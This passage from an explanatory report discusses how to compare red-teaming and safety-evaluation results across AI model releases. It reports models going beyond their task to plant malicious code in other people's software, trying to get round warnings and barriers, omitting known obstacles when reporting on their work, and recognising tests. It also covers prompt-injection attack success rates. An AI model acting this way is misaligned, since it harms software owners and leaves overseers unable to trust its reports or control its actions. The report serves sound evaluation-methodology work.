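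GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra came out in the summer and early autumn of 2026. For each, four private organisations attacked the safeguards with more access than ordinary users have. OpenAI doesn't name the organisations in the Astra card, so readers can't tell whether the same people took part both times.

For Astra, a jailbreak had to get round OpenAI's policies, and its severity also depended on how much of the model's ability it preserved. None of the four organisations found one that met the criteria. OpenAI didn't say how many jailbreaks the private organisations had found in GPT-5.6, so there is no earlier figure to compare this with. The most successful outside tester of GPT-5.6 was the UK AI Security Institute, which broke the model's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its tests. Its work doesn't appear in the Astra card's section on red teaming for jailbreaks.

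The amounts of automated searching aren't comparable either. OpenAI reported over 700,000 hours of chip time for GPT-5.6 and described its safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. The figure for Astra, about 200,000 hours, covers only one part of the search and excludes the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing power.

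Better evidence that Astra is more robust comes from tests run on both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan used 1,810 saved attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent for Astra. The attacks came from competitions held up to April 2026, before either model's launch, so the way Gray Swan chose them probably doesn't favour Astra much. OpenAI's claim of greater robustness therefore holds for these attacks and for its own automated ones, but the human red teaming adds little support for it.

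Two tests ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite order. The UK institute simulated a cybersecurity exercise in which a model could go beyond its task and plant malicious code in other people's software. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, while GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of runs. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a warning or barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Both results can be right because the situations differed. Astra is also better at hacking, so it may have completed attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol would have started but failed to finish.

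The wording of the task strongly affected the institute's results. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. A comparison of releases using only the explicit wording might have found almost no difference.

In the summary that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did about equally well on most alignment tests, although GPT-6.2 Astra more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests. OpenAI doesn't say in the summary whether human testers or automated tests revealed the drop in resistance, or whether the same people tested both releases.

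The reported decline is fairly convincing, since a developer has little reason to exaggerate it, but it describes the model before the adjustment. The claim of similar alignment is less convincing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, so it could behave worse outside them despite equal scores. thezvi goes further, arguing that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the challenge grows with each model and the tests become more misleading.

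Outside evaluators also disagreed about how much the model's abilities had changed. OpenAI's biological tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. These tests measured ability and did not try to break safeguards, but they show that the apparent difference between two releases can depend on who evaluates them.

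The main difficulty in comparing results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is deciding what counts as a failure. Internal and external red teams tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic, those safeguards passed any cybersecurity request they detected to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester could therefore have received answers from two models in one session, and the record would need to show which model gave each answer.

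Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that users may now look for vulnerabilities in source code. If a tester got each release to search for them, it might count as a failure for Fable 5 but would be permitted behaviour for Fable 5.1, so a fall in the number of findings could come entirely from the new policy. Anyone comparing the two releases should judge all the transcripts under both the old rule and the new one. Anthropic's statement covers what the safeguards are meant to block, so checking whether they block it equally well would also require running the same attacks on both releases.

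### When the old release is gone

All of these designs require access to the old release. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Buntz reported that the public still couldn't use Fable 5 two weeks later. Anthropic was working to restore access, but in the meantime outsiders couldn't compare newer models with it.

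Some model versions never reach outsiders. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Public testers can compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra but can't find out whether a weakness in the later model first appeared in GPT-6.1 Astra.

Saved transcripts solve part of the problem. If Owen's supplier withdraws release 1, he can still have new judges score the old conversations under a new rule, which removes differences in judging. But he can't find out how release 1 would have responded to an attack invented later.

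Owen can prepare for this by including an open-weight model in every round of testing and running it on the company's own computers, where the supplier can't withdraw or alter it. If testers find twice as many failures in that model as they did a year earlier, they have probably become more skilled, or its weaknesses have become better known. He would then know not to attribute all of a similar rise to the pharmacy's new release.
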